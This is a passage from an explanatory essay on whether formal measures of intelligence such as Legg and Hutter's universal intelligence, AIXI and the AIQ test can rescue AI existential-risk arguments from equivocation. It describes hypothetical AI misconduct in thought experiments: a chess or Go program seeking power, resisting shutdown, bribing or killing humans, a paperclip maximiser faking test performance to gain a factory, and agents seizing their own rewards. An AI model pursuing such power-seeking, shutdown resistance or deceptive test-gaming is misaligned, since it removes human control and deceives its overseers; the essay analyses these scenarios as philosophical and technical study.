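# Formal single measures of intelligence as a remedy for equivocation in AI risk arguments

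## The equivocation objection and what a single measure would have to do

The standard argument that artificial intelligence (AI) threatens human survival leans on the word "intelligence". Machines will become far more intelligent than people, people will be unable to control them, and high intelligence is no guarantee of decent aims. Critics object that the word shifts its meaning along the way. If so, the argument equivocates: one word has two senses in it, and the premises do not combine to give the conclusion. (Every bank lends money, the river has two banks, so two things beside the river lend money.)

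One proposed remedy is to replace the word "intelligence" with a single, exactly defined formal quantity, so that every premise is about the same thing. Mathematicians, AI researchers and psychologists have produced a fair number of candidates. Whether a candidate can support the argument depends on what exactly the argument needs, which is a separate question from whether the candidate measures intelligence well.

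### Two premises, two senses

The reasoning goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it, and most of the later worry is about that condition.

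Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, boil the later literature down to this:

- Premise 1 (singularity claim): superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
- Premise 2 (orthogonality thesis): intelligence at any level is compatible with any goals.
- Conclusion: humanity faces an existential risk from superintelligent AI.

Premise 2 comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that intelligence and final goals are orthogonal, meaning that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a step towards something else. Bostrom's examples of final goals are deliberately silly, such as counting grains of sand or maximising the number of paperclips. He says "more or less" to allow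 for a few exceptions. A system with very low intelligence may lack the memory for very complex motivations, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true. Their complaint is that each is true in its own sense of "intelligence". For the singularity claim they go to Bostrom's later definition of a superintelligence, a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters. That is human intelligence, only more of it, and they call it general intelligence. In the orthogonality paper, by contrast, Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is instrumental intelligence, close kin to the definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, on which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.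 With subscripts for the two senses, the argument becomes:

- Premise 1*: superintelligent$_g$ AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
- Premise 2*: intelligence$_i$ at any level is compatible with any goals.
- Conclusion*: humanity faces an existential risk from superintelligent$_{g,i}$ AI.

Both premises may now be true, but the conclusion does not follow. An obvious way to repair the argument is to say that instrumental intelligence is presumably part of general intelligence, so a generally superintelligent machine would have plenty of it. Müller and Cannon anticipated this reply and answered that orthogonality would then hold only for the instrumental part of the machine's mind, while the remaining part might determine its goals.

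### The two horns

To avoid equivocation, both premises must use the same sense of intelligence. If they use the general sense, an intellect far beyond the human one should be able to question its goals, as people can. People often reflect on their goals when two of them conflict, and a person raised to do nothing but count grains of sand could come to doubt that it was worth doing, and stop. Müller and Cannon see four ways to resist this conclusion: intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals; they can but would not; they would reflect but never revise their goals; or they would revise them but not act on the revision. They reply that all four conflict with the fact that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revision.

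That fact is weaker evidence than they take it to be. It shows that some intelligent agents revise their goals. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so refuting it requires a reason why every sufficiently intelligent agent would revise its goals in a benign direction.

If the argument uses the instrumental sense of intelligence throughout, the loss of control looks doubtful. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo and AlphaZero already reach their goals far better than any human, and they endanger nobody. A chess program optimises its play on an eight-by-eight board and has no information about anything else, including what the pieces look like. Müller and Cannon call such a boundary a frame and ask how a purely instrumental system gets out of one. Their test case is a thought experiment by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, in which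 a computer with the goal of maximising its chess performance can become dangerous only by considering things beyond the board. It works out that more computing power, a secure electricity supply and its own survival would help, and perhaps concludes that killing all humans is the safest course.

They compare a foot soldier with the general of an army. The soldier finds good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose the battle to win the war. They suspect that stories about dangerous instrumental intelligence start by describing a soldier and end by describing a general, who can reflect on goals.

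To press the point they invent "AlphaGo+++", a hugely improved Go program with instrumental superintelligence. On the standard picture, as they see it, four thoughts are accessible to this system:

- a bribe would win the game, so robbing a bank to pay for it makes sense;
- winning is impossible after somebody switches the system off;
- more power over the world means a better chance of reaching its goals;
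- killing all humans would improve its chance of winning.

Ten others are inaccessible:

- superior play is a more honourable way to win than bribery;
- the system is responsible for its actions;
- world domination would involve suppressing others, with suffering and violations of rights;
- killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal;
- keeping promises is better than breaking them;
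- stabbing the human hurts and is therefore something to avoid;
- some things are more important than winning at Go;
- consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones;
- some goals are better than others;
- more overall utility is better than less.

Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that a machine could plan a bribe but not realise that stabbing hurts people. They are right about the line as they draw it, because planning a bribe requires predicting people, and a system could hardly do that without knowing that stabbing hurts them. But a defender of the standard argument need not draw the line there, because a system can know that stabbing hurts people and be indifferent to it.

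### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) denies that there are two kinds of intelligence to confuse. Intelligence may have many dimensions, but every aspect he can think of would serve some goal, and he proposes to treat all of it as instrumental until somebody produces a clear counterexample.

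Two of the four escape routes fail immediately. A superintelligence that cannot reflect on its goals contradicts the definition of superintelligence. One that revises its goals but does not act on them contradicts the meaning of "goal", since an AI's goal is whatever it acts towards. Häggström leaves open how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals, which may depend on its design. The remaining possibility is that it reflects on its goals but does not revise them, and on this point the reply offers an argument.

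Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers switching its goal to preserving ecosystems. It needs a criterion for comparing the two goals, and because it has not switched yet, that criterion is still the number of paperclips each choice would produce. Keeping its goal would usually produce more, so the machine keeps it. The exceptions are strategic. For example, a stronger AI might threaten to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds, but offer a permanent heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximiser converts to ecosystem preservation. Converting would then produce more paperclips, so the machine would rewrite its goal. Bostrom also allows for such cases, such as an agent that adopts promise-keeping as a final goal so that others will trust it in a deal.

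Häggström finds an ambiguity in the word "accessible" as applied to the fourteen thoughts. A proposition is weakly accessible to a system that can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible to one that can also conclude that it is. Everything on the list is weakly accessible to a superintelligence, but not necessarily strongly accessible, because greater intelligence makes it harder to accept false propositions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. For an agent that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go. If killing all humans would leave the number of wins unchanged, the proposition that killing them has negative utility is false, and the agent's intelligence leads it to reject that proposition.

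The argument that an agent judges goals by its present goals works only if "negative utility" and "better" refer to the agent's own goal. Müller and Cannon clearly meant more by them, so the dispute depends on moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Häggström points out that realism alone would not stop the paperclip maximiser. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to learn the moral truths (cognitivism, in Häggström's usage), and knowing them would have to compel it to act on them (internalism). Together, these three conditions are called the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If they hold, the argument mostly fails. Häggström also concedes that the argument was slightly circular, since a machine with a stable paperclip goal is possible only if the Tall Order is false.

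Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards realism and 41% towards internalism, with 45% for the opposite view, externalism. Realism and internalism therefore both have substantial support, though Dung adds that realists are more likely than others to be externalists. Dung also doubts that internalism would help even if it were true. A strong internalist holds that nobody can sincerely judge "I ought to do this" and feel no pull to do it. If a machine calls killing wrong and goes on killing, the internalist will conclude that it was not making a sincere moral judgement, but that conclusion does not make the machine any less dangerous.

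Bostrom tried to stay neutral on these questions. He argued that even if some moral facts motivate anyone who fully comprehends them, an agent could have flawless instrumental rationality and still lack some other faculty that full comprehension requires. This is a fair defence of orthogonality for instrumental intelligence, but it is much weaker for an intellect that beats humans in virtually all domains, presumably including moral comprehension, so the charge of equivocation has some force here. Dung answers by granting the machine every moral ability and denying only that it cares about morality. Müller and Cannon had also considered moral insight without moral motivation, but as an extra premise that would need its own defence and make the orthogonality thesis superfluous. Dung takes it to be what the thesis meant from the start, a claim about goals and not about moral reasoning, and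 this is the better reading of the text.

Moral realism does not settle the outcome either. If the true morality were hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure counts, a machine that obeyed it might turn human bodies into matter that feels more pleasure per kilogram, a possibility Häggström takes from Bostrom. *Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful, and gives humans and AI "a decent chance" of agreeing on values if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, but it too leaves open what those truths are and how anyone finds them. Häggström concludes only that the Tall Order deserves some probability short of certainty, which lowers the risk without removing it.

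Another challenge to the goal-keeping step does not depend on moral realism. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent that drops a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because the goal is gone by the time of the failure. A critic in the online discussion of their paper replies with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue over two days and will lose that goal unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic says that if she does not press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that prevents it. The critic seems right about an agent that ranks whole futures by its present goal. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also finds, using decision theory, that instrumental rationality favours preserving one's desires, even when those desires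 are random. Whether a real machine would rank futures by its present goal depends on its design, and no definition of intelligence can settle that.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and rejects the separation itself, arguing that evolved intelligence is value-laden because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That is a reasonable point about organisms, but Dung observes that engineers can train a system to excel at more or less any reward function, including a meaningless one such as driving a video-game vehicle in circles to collect points. Dung leaves open whether the same holds for the broad real-world ability of a superintelligence.

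Häggström's reply does well on the first horn, short of the Tall Order, but less well on the second. If all intelligence is instrumental, the chess program and the conqueror differ in how much of it they have, or in how widely it applies, and the standard argument needs to explain what "how much" means.

### Three premises and four tests

Premise 1 in Müller and Cannon's version is really two claims. One is about what AI systems will become, the other about what people could do about it, and the evidence for them is of different kinds. *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on a paper by the philosopher Herman Cappelen and colleagues, quotes an argument that makes the same cut without the word "intelligence": AI systems will improve until they are extremely powerful, and if they become extremely powerful they will destroy humanity. "Powerful" makes the danger easier to believe in. It also makes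 the growth harder to establish, since becoming powerful takes more than becoming clever. With X for whatever quantity replaces intelligence, the premises are:

- Growth premise: AI systems will come to have far more X than humans, partly by designing better successors.
- Danger premise: humans could not control a system with far more X than they have.
- Orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of X can go with more or less any final goal.

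Even with a single measure of intelligence, the risk argument is incomplete, because orthogonality implies only that bad goals are possible, not that they are likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) addresses this gap with the claim that most final goals would give a rational agent reason to seek power, so nobody should be extremely confident before deployment that a new system will not seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) replies that the leading defences of this claim do not establish a version strong enough for the risk argument. The choice of measure has little bearing on this dispute.

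Stipulating one meaning for X cures the equivocation, and it does so too easily. Let X be height. Machines have come to be far taller than humans; humans could not control anything far taller than themselves; a machine of any height can serve any goal. There is no equivocation here, and the premises fit together as well as they ever did. But the danger premise is absurd, as any crane operator could confirm. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. It is sound if, in addition, the premises are true, and a definition can secure only the validity. So a candidate for X has to pass four tests:

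1. It means the same thing in each premise.
2. People can apply it to real systems, humans included.
3. Its scale has meaningful units, so that "far more" has a definite sense.
4. Each premise is plausible when X stands in it.

Height easily passes the first three. A defender could try to save it, or any other X, by adding a bridge premise that links a score to the ability that a premise is about. In the philosopher David Chalmers's argument, for instance, one capacity explodes and a correlated capacity that people care about increases with it. The disputed step is then the bridge premise.

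### When an explosion depends on the scale

Whether the argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds can depend on the third test. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out Good's reasoning as a chain. The first machine beyond human level exceeds its creator's intelligence by some amount δ. Each machine then creates a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, and enough such steps lead to superintelligence. The crucial assumption is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers remarks that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

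Suppose four successive machines score 100, 200, 400 and 800. The scores double each time, and so do the gains between them. The base-2 logarithms of these scores are about 6.64, 7.64, 8.64 and 9.64, which rise by one each time. On this scale the growth is steady rather than explosive, although the machines and their order are the same. A stronger rescaling divides each score by the sum of that score and 100. This gives 0.50, 0.67, 0.80 and 0.89, and no machine can reach 1. If the best human scored 100 on the original scale, that human scores 0.50 on this one, and nothing could be twice as intelligent by this measure.

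Which of these descriptions is right depends on the type of scale, a notion from the psychologist S. S. Stevens that *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies to AI. Each type is defined by the transformations that preserve the meaning of the scores. On an ordinal scale, only the order is meaningful, so any strictly increasing transformation is allowed and all three versions of the scores above are equally correct. On an interval scale, differences are meaningful too, so one may multiply every score by a positive number and add a constant, but not take logarithms. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so only a change of unit is allowed and "twice as much" makes sense.

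A day at 20 °C is not twice as hot as one at 10 °C, since in Fahrenheit the same two days are at 68 and 50. Kelvin and Rankine both start from absolute zero and differ only in their unit, so a temperature that is double another in one is also double in the other. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) uses Kelvin and Rankine to explain that a ratio scale of machine ability would require scores from two versions of the test to be proportional, with no offset between them.

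One of Chalmers's definitions describes superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This compares two differences, so it needs an interval scale. Another defines it as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times, which needs a ratio scale. Chalmers's remedy for the rescaling problem is to admit only measures that agree well enough with intuitive ones. But intuition is a poor guide to units, since few people could say how many times more intelligent a human is than a mouse, even though most would rank the human higher.

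Test scores do not clearly supply units either. Item response theory is a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and the difficulty of the questions together, from right and wrong answers. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* gives an ability score of this kind as its example of an interval scale with an arbitrary zero. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports that some researchers defend interval or ratio readings of such scores, while others point out that any order-preserving transformation of the scores gives an equally valid model. If the latter are right, the scores are ordinal, and whether one score is double another depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

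This problem affects some of the three premises more than others. Orthogonality holds under any rescaling because it concerns levels, and an order is enough to define levels. The danger premise also needs only an order if "far more" is replaced with a level above which humans lose control. The growth premise can be partly restated in the same way, since machines that pass that level on one scale will pass it on every scale with the same order. But this version loses Good's reason for expecting them to pass it. "Each step is at least as big as the last" has no meaning without units, and an endless series of improvements can stay below a fixed level forever, as the scores that never reach 1 do. A defender who has only an order needs another reason to think that the improvements will reach that level.

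## Universal intelligence and why it cannot be computed

The phrase "the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" doesn't let anyone tell whether one machine has more of that ability than another, or how much more. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) turned the phrase into a formula for a quantity they called universal intelligence. It puts every agent on one scale, from one that acts at random to an ideal learner, and makes no reference to humans. An agent that is superb at one game and hopeless at everything else gets a very low score, which answers the objection to the instrumental sense of "intelligence" that Müller and Cannon base on game-playing programs.

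### The formula, piece by piece

The set-up comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. An environment sends an agent an observation and a reward, the agent sends back an action, and the cycle repeats. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar they add up to is the reward. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, a good player notices and changes the guess.

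A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. If the rule involves chance, it gives a probability for each action. An environment, written μ, is the corresponding rule for observations and rewards. These definitions don't specify how either rule works internally, so π could be a program, a huge table of answers or a person pressing buttons.

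The tester needs a way to tell the agent what to aim at. Building the goal into the agent would limit each agent to a single goal, and explaining the goal in words would require language, which even a clever dog lacks. Legg and Hutter therefore use rewards, as animal trainers do. The agent always tries to get as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns it, such as winning at chess, solving a puzzle, or collecting paperclips.

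Adding up the rewards takes some care. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another earns 0.2 a round during 80 rounds of exploration and 1.0 from then on. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. The usual solution is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but any fixed rate makes the agent short-sighted beyond some distance. At 5% a round, for example, it plans only about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a rate by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of a policy in an environment is then simply its expected total reward:

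$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\,[\,r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \cdots\,]$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward in the first round, $r_2$ the reward in the second, and so on, and $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over everything in the game that depends on chance.

Legg and Hutter take the "wide range" to be every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. An agent that prefers simple explanations should do well on average if simple environments count for more.

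Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference machine, the universal computer on which program lengths are measured. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a short loop prints it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so the weight is $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Multiplying each value by its weight and adding up gives the universal intelligence of the policy, written with the Greek letter upsilon:

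$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where E is the set of all the admitted environments. The weights, and so the scores, depend on the choice of reference machine.

Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty. For example, an environment with an elaborate structure is complex, but it is as easy as possible if it gives full reward whatever the agent does.

### Three environments and a few agents

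Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities 2, 4 and 10. Agent A earns 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in them, and agent B earns 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0.

| Complexity | Weight | A earns | Added to A's score | B earns | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.2250 | 0.5 | 0.1250 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.0313 | 0.9 | 0.0563 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.0010 |
| Total | | | 0.256 | | 0.182 |

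A scores much higher than B, although B does better in two of the three environments and performs perfectly in the most complex one. The simplest environment has 256 times the weight of the most complex, so B's perfect performance in the latter adds less than 0.001 to its score. Υ at least has clearer units than an ordinary test score, because once the reference machine is fixed, an agent with twice the Υ collects twice the weighted reward.

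Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does badly for a similar reason. Its value in the chess environment is very high, but chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue scores little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a basic learner that keeps a table of which action led to reward after which observation. AlphaGo is likewise not a superintelligence of any kind on this measure, so its harmlessness is not evidence against the danger premise.

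They then improve the basic learner step by step. A version that remembers two rounds instead of one can discover that alternating between two actions earns reward. A version that also looks two rewards ahead can handle a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward each round and climbing gives none, but sliding down gives sixteen times what resting would have. An agent that considers only its next reward stays at the bottom, except when it climbs by accident. Υ ranks these agents in the order most people would.

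AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had devised earlier, has the highest possible Υ when both are defined on the same reference machine, so the scale has an upper limit. In each round, AIXI takes every computable environment that fits the history so far, weights it by simplicity, works through all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI, so AIXI ranks highest because of how Υ was defined.

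AIXI is uncomputable, meaning that no program can carry it out. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to its score. Their proof uses a version of the measure that discounts later rewards. The policy looks up AIXI's actions in a table that covers every possible history of the first k rounds, then repeats one fixed action forever. If k is large enough, the remaining rewards barely affect the score. Filling in the table would require knowing AIXI's actions, and the table would be impractically large. Legg and Hutter would still call such a table intelligent, since they care about what an agent achieves, not how.

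### Orthogonality and the reward signal

At first sight, the orthogonality thesis seems very secure if Υ is the measure of intelligence. Rewards come from outside the agent, and the set E includes environments that reward making paperclips, destroying paperclips and counting grains of sand. The formula gives simpler goals more weight but otherwise treats all goals alike.

However, the thesis is about the agent's own final goals. Suppose a paperclip maximiser has its goal built in, understands its surroundings very well and plans far ahead, but treats the reward signal as just another piece of data. In an environment that rewards good chess, it will look for ways to make paperclips, and its Υ will be whatever reward it happens to collect along the way.

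Alexander and Hutter (2021) show exactly how bad that score is in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*. They allow rewards between −1 and 1, so environments can also punish. Every environment then has a twin with all its rewards reversed. They choose a reference machine on which the two always have equal complexity, which they can do by starting each program with a keyword that determines whether to reverse the rewards. An agent that ignores rewards behaves the same way in both twins, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other, with the same weight, and its Υ is exactly 0.

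An agent that acts at random also scores 0, as does a machine that does nothing, so both tie with the brilliant paperclip maximiser. Strictly, the result covers only agents that ignore the reward numbers, and a clever maximiser might use them as clues to where the paperclips are. Such a maximiser would still score 0 if it acted the same way when every reward had the opposite sign, because the same cancellation would apply.

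An agent whose final goal is to make paperclips can score well only if it pursues rewards as a means to that goal. It may do so if it believes that a good test result will persuade its owners to give it a factory. Its score then depends on that belief, and an agent with the same abilities but no such belief would score nothing. A good score would be compatible with any final goal.

The thesis therefore fails for policies when X is Υ. High Υ requires pursuing reward, for its own sake or as a means, so a policy that pursues a fixed goal without regard to reward cannot reach it, however able the policy is. Alexander and Hutter come near this point when they discuss whether to ignore the minus sign of a negative Υ. An agent that reliably collects punishments has a strongly negative Υ, yet getting every answer wrong in a true-or-false test is as hard as getting every answer right. Taking the absolute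 value of Υ would give such an agent credit for wanting punishment, and they remark that this would fit Bostrom's orthogonality thesis better. They treat both versions as valid, with Υ measuring performance and its absolute value measuring the ability to push rewards to either extreme. But the absolute value makes room for only one more goal, and the paperclip maximiser still scores 0.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) is stricter and defines Υ only for agents whose utility, the quantity they try to maximise, is the reward from the environment. Otherwise an agent could get a high score just by assigning high utility to everything. On this reading, the paperclip maximiser has no Υ, and the orthogonality thesis cannot be stated for it. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) calls it debatable whether intelligence requires goals, and assumes a numerical reward for practical reasons.

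A defender can save the thesis by applying it to designs instead of policies. A design, in this sense, is a method of learning and planning with a slot for a goal. AIXI is an example, since one can replace "reward" in its instructions with "estimated number of paperclips" and leave the rest as it is. Υ then measures how well the design does when the slot is connected to the reward signal, and the thesis becomes: a design with more or less any Υ can have more or less any goal in its slot. Legg and Hutter provide some support for this when they say that a more accurate framework would have three parts: an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and issues rewards. They fold the goal system into the environment for convenience. (An agent with full control of its own rewards could simply award itself the maximum in every round, which they compare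 to taking drugs.)

How many goals fit into the slot depends on what a reward can express. The reward hypothesis, proposed by the AI researcher Richard Sutton, holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines this claim using the standard axioms of rational choice and one further axiom, both for an agent's own goals and for a designer's goals for the agent. Somebody who doubts the axioms may doubt that every goal fits, but "more or less any" allows for exceptions, and the goal of making paperclips is easy to express as a reward.

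The restated thesis seems right for designs with a slot for a goal, where it is true almost by construction. One problem is that the dangerous machine in the argument already has a particular goal, and that machine's own Υ may be 0. The argument therefore needs another premise, that a design that does well with the reward signal does about as well with another goal in the slot. This is plausible for something like AIXI, but it could fail for a design that relies on frequent correction. An agent with a reward signal learns how it is doing in every round, whereas a paperclip maximiser has to estimate the number of paperclips from what it observes, and nobody corrects it when it is wrong.

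The other drawback is that some agents have no slot for a goal. If an animal's learning is tied up with its needs, as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues, it has no separate goal to remove and replace. The same may be true of a neural network whose training has shaped its skills and goals together. Bostrom's thesis was about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so a single design with a slot at each level of intelligence would be enough to support it. But we can't learn much from such designs about the machines that companies actually build.

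### Why no program can work out Υ

Computing Υ requires its weights, which in turn require Kolmogorov complexity (K), and no program can compute K for every string. Suppose one could. A second program could then use it to search all strings, from the shortest up, and print the first one whose complexity is above a million bits. If the complexity program and the search loop together take up 50,000 bits, and writing down "one million" takes another 20 or so, the second program is a little over 50,000 bits long. Yet it prints a string that no program of up to a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the complexity program cannot exist. The same argument rules out a longer complexity program, because replacing the million with a far larger number adds only a few bits.

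Brute force does not work either. To find the shortest program for a string, one could run every program shorter than the best one known, but some of those never stop, and no general method can identify them (this is the halting problem). The search can therefore lower the estimate of K, but it can never rule out that a shorter program that is still running will eventually print the string. The set E raises the same problem, since there is no general way to tell whether a program's total reward will stay within the limit of 1.

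Υ is known for some agents, even though no procedure takes an arbitrary policy and returns its score. On Alexander and Hutter's symmetric machine, for example, every agent that ignores rewards scores exactly 0, which can be shown without calculating any weights.

Alexander and Hutter also show that on some symmetric machines no procedure can determine even whether a score is positive or negative. In their example, an environment gives the agent a reward of 0.01 and then lets it submit a computer program. If the agent submits one, it receives −0.51, the program runs, and the agent receives 1 if the program ever stops. The total is 0.50 if the program stops and −0.50 if it does not. On some symmetric reference machines, this environment and its twin outweigh all the others. An agent can tell from the first reward which of the two it is in, so it can submit a program in the original and do nothing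 in the twin, where it loses 0.01. Its two totals then add up to 0.49 if the program stops and −0.51 if it runs forever. Computing the sign of this agent's Υ would therefore solve the halting problem. They leave open whether the sign is computable on any other symmetric machine.

### What this does to the premises

An uncomputable quantity can still appear in a true premise. Whether a given program ever stops is a matter of fact, and the answer is easy to prove for many programs, although no general method works for all of them. Legg and Hutter defend their definition by comparing it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run a set of statistical tests. If passing those tests were the definition, somebody could construct a sequence that had an obvious pattern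 but still counted as random. It is therefore better to define the concept cleanly and accept that tests only approximate it. This is a good reply to the objection that Υ is meaningless, but it does not help meet the requirement that people can apply X to real systems.

Ranking two agents is sometimes easier than scoring them, since it takes only the sign of the difference. But environments left out of the comparison can reverse the ranking, as the example with A and B shows. The weights of its three environments add up to about 0.31. All the weights together cannot exceed 1, so the omitted environments could have a total weight of up to 0.69, and A's lead is only 0.07. If B did clearly better in most of them, B would have the higher Υ. A ranking is certain only when the lead in the known environments is too large for the others to reverse, or when a general argument covers the others.

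One such argument would be that A is at least as good as B in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that this is never true when all computable environments are included. For any two different policies, there is a history after which they act differently. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives full reward forever after the first policy's action and no reward ever again after the second's. Another environment does the reverse, so neither policy is at least as good as the other in every environment.

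Legg and Hutter also describe a game in which a less intelligent player can do better. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player wins the note by saying yes. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player says yes, and the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots. A player who had not noticed the pattern might have said no and lived. Every ranking by Υ therefore depends on how much weight such environments receive, and nobody can compute those weights. Legg and Hutter say that for more complex agents it is usually difficult to establish by theory which has more universal intelligence.

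*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) studies ways of comparing agents without giving them numbers. It also proves that no single environment can serve as a good measure of intelligence, so a tester has to use many environments and decide how much each one counts.

We can still gather evidence about Υ, because random sampling can weight environments by simplicity without computing K. If a coin toss decides each bit of a program, a given program of n bits comes up with probability $2^{-n}$. Simple environments have short programs, so they come up more often. An agent's average reward over many such programs therefore estimates a quantity very similar to Υ.

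Another option is to replace K with a complexity measure that includes running time and is therefore computable. Legg and Hutter mention Levin complexity and Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, and *Measuring Intelligence through Games* also proposes the Speed Prior. This replacement changes X in the risk argument, so either all three premises must switch to the new quantity or the defender must add a bridge premise from the new quantity to Υ.

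The growth premise also requires a figure for humans, which has the least evidence behind it. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses. They wonder whether humans might have no more universal intelligence than some existing learning algorithms, and say that only experiments could tell. If they don't have more, the growth premise might have been partly true in 2007, without any consequences that anybody noticed.

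### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the sampling idea into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient or AIQ. (It is not a quotient, as they admit, but people know what IQ is.) The estimate is a plain average over N randomly generated programs:

$$\text{AIQ}(\pi) = \frac{R_1 + R_2 + \cdots + R_N}{N}$$

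where $R_1$ is the reward that the agent actually collects in one trial with the first program, $R_2$ the reward with the second, and so on. The formula contains no weights because the sampling has already supplied them. This saves a great deal of work. An older test by other researchers, the C-test, did compute complexities, and a single program of 15 symbols required running over two trillion others.

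Legg and Veness chose BF, a tiny programming language by Urban Müller, as the reference machine. It has eight one-character instructions, which move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number under it, read, write and loop. Every string of instructions they sample is a valid program, so random generation is easy. They added a ninth instruction that writes a random symbol. In each round, the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes one symbol for the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and then another for the observation. The first bit of each program determines whether the rewards are reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

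There is no general way to determine whether a program will stop, so Legg and Veness gave each program 1,000 steps per round and discarded those that took longer. About 90% stayed within the limit. They also dropped the rule that total reward may not exceed 1, because they could not check it, and used trials of fixed length instead.

They tested six agents:

- Random acts at random.
- Freq works out the average reward of each action and usually picks the best, ignoring its observations.
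- Q(0) is a standard form of Q-learning, which learns how much reward to expect from each action in each situation.
- Q(λ) is a more general form of Q-learning.
- HLQ(λ) is similar but adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI is a computable approximation of AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

Most agents faced 10,000 sampled programs in each test, but MC-AIXI faced fewer because it needs so much computation. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked from lowest to highest in the order listed above, with Random at zero. In shorter trials, the learning agents scored lower. The other agents kept their order, but MC-AIXI ranked lower, apparently because its elaborate model takes a long time to learn. Legg and Veness then varied MC-AIXI's two main settings. More planning consistently raised its score. A longer memory helped up to a length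 of 8 and then seemed to stop helping, though the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

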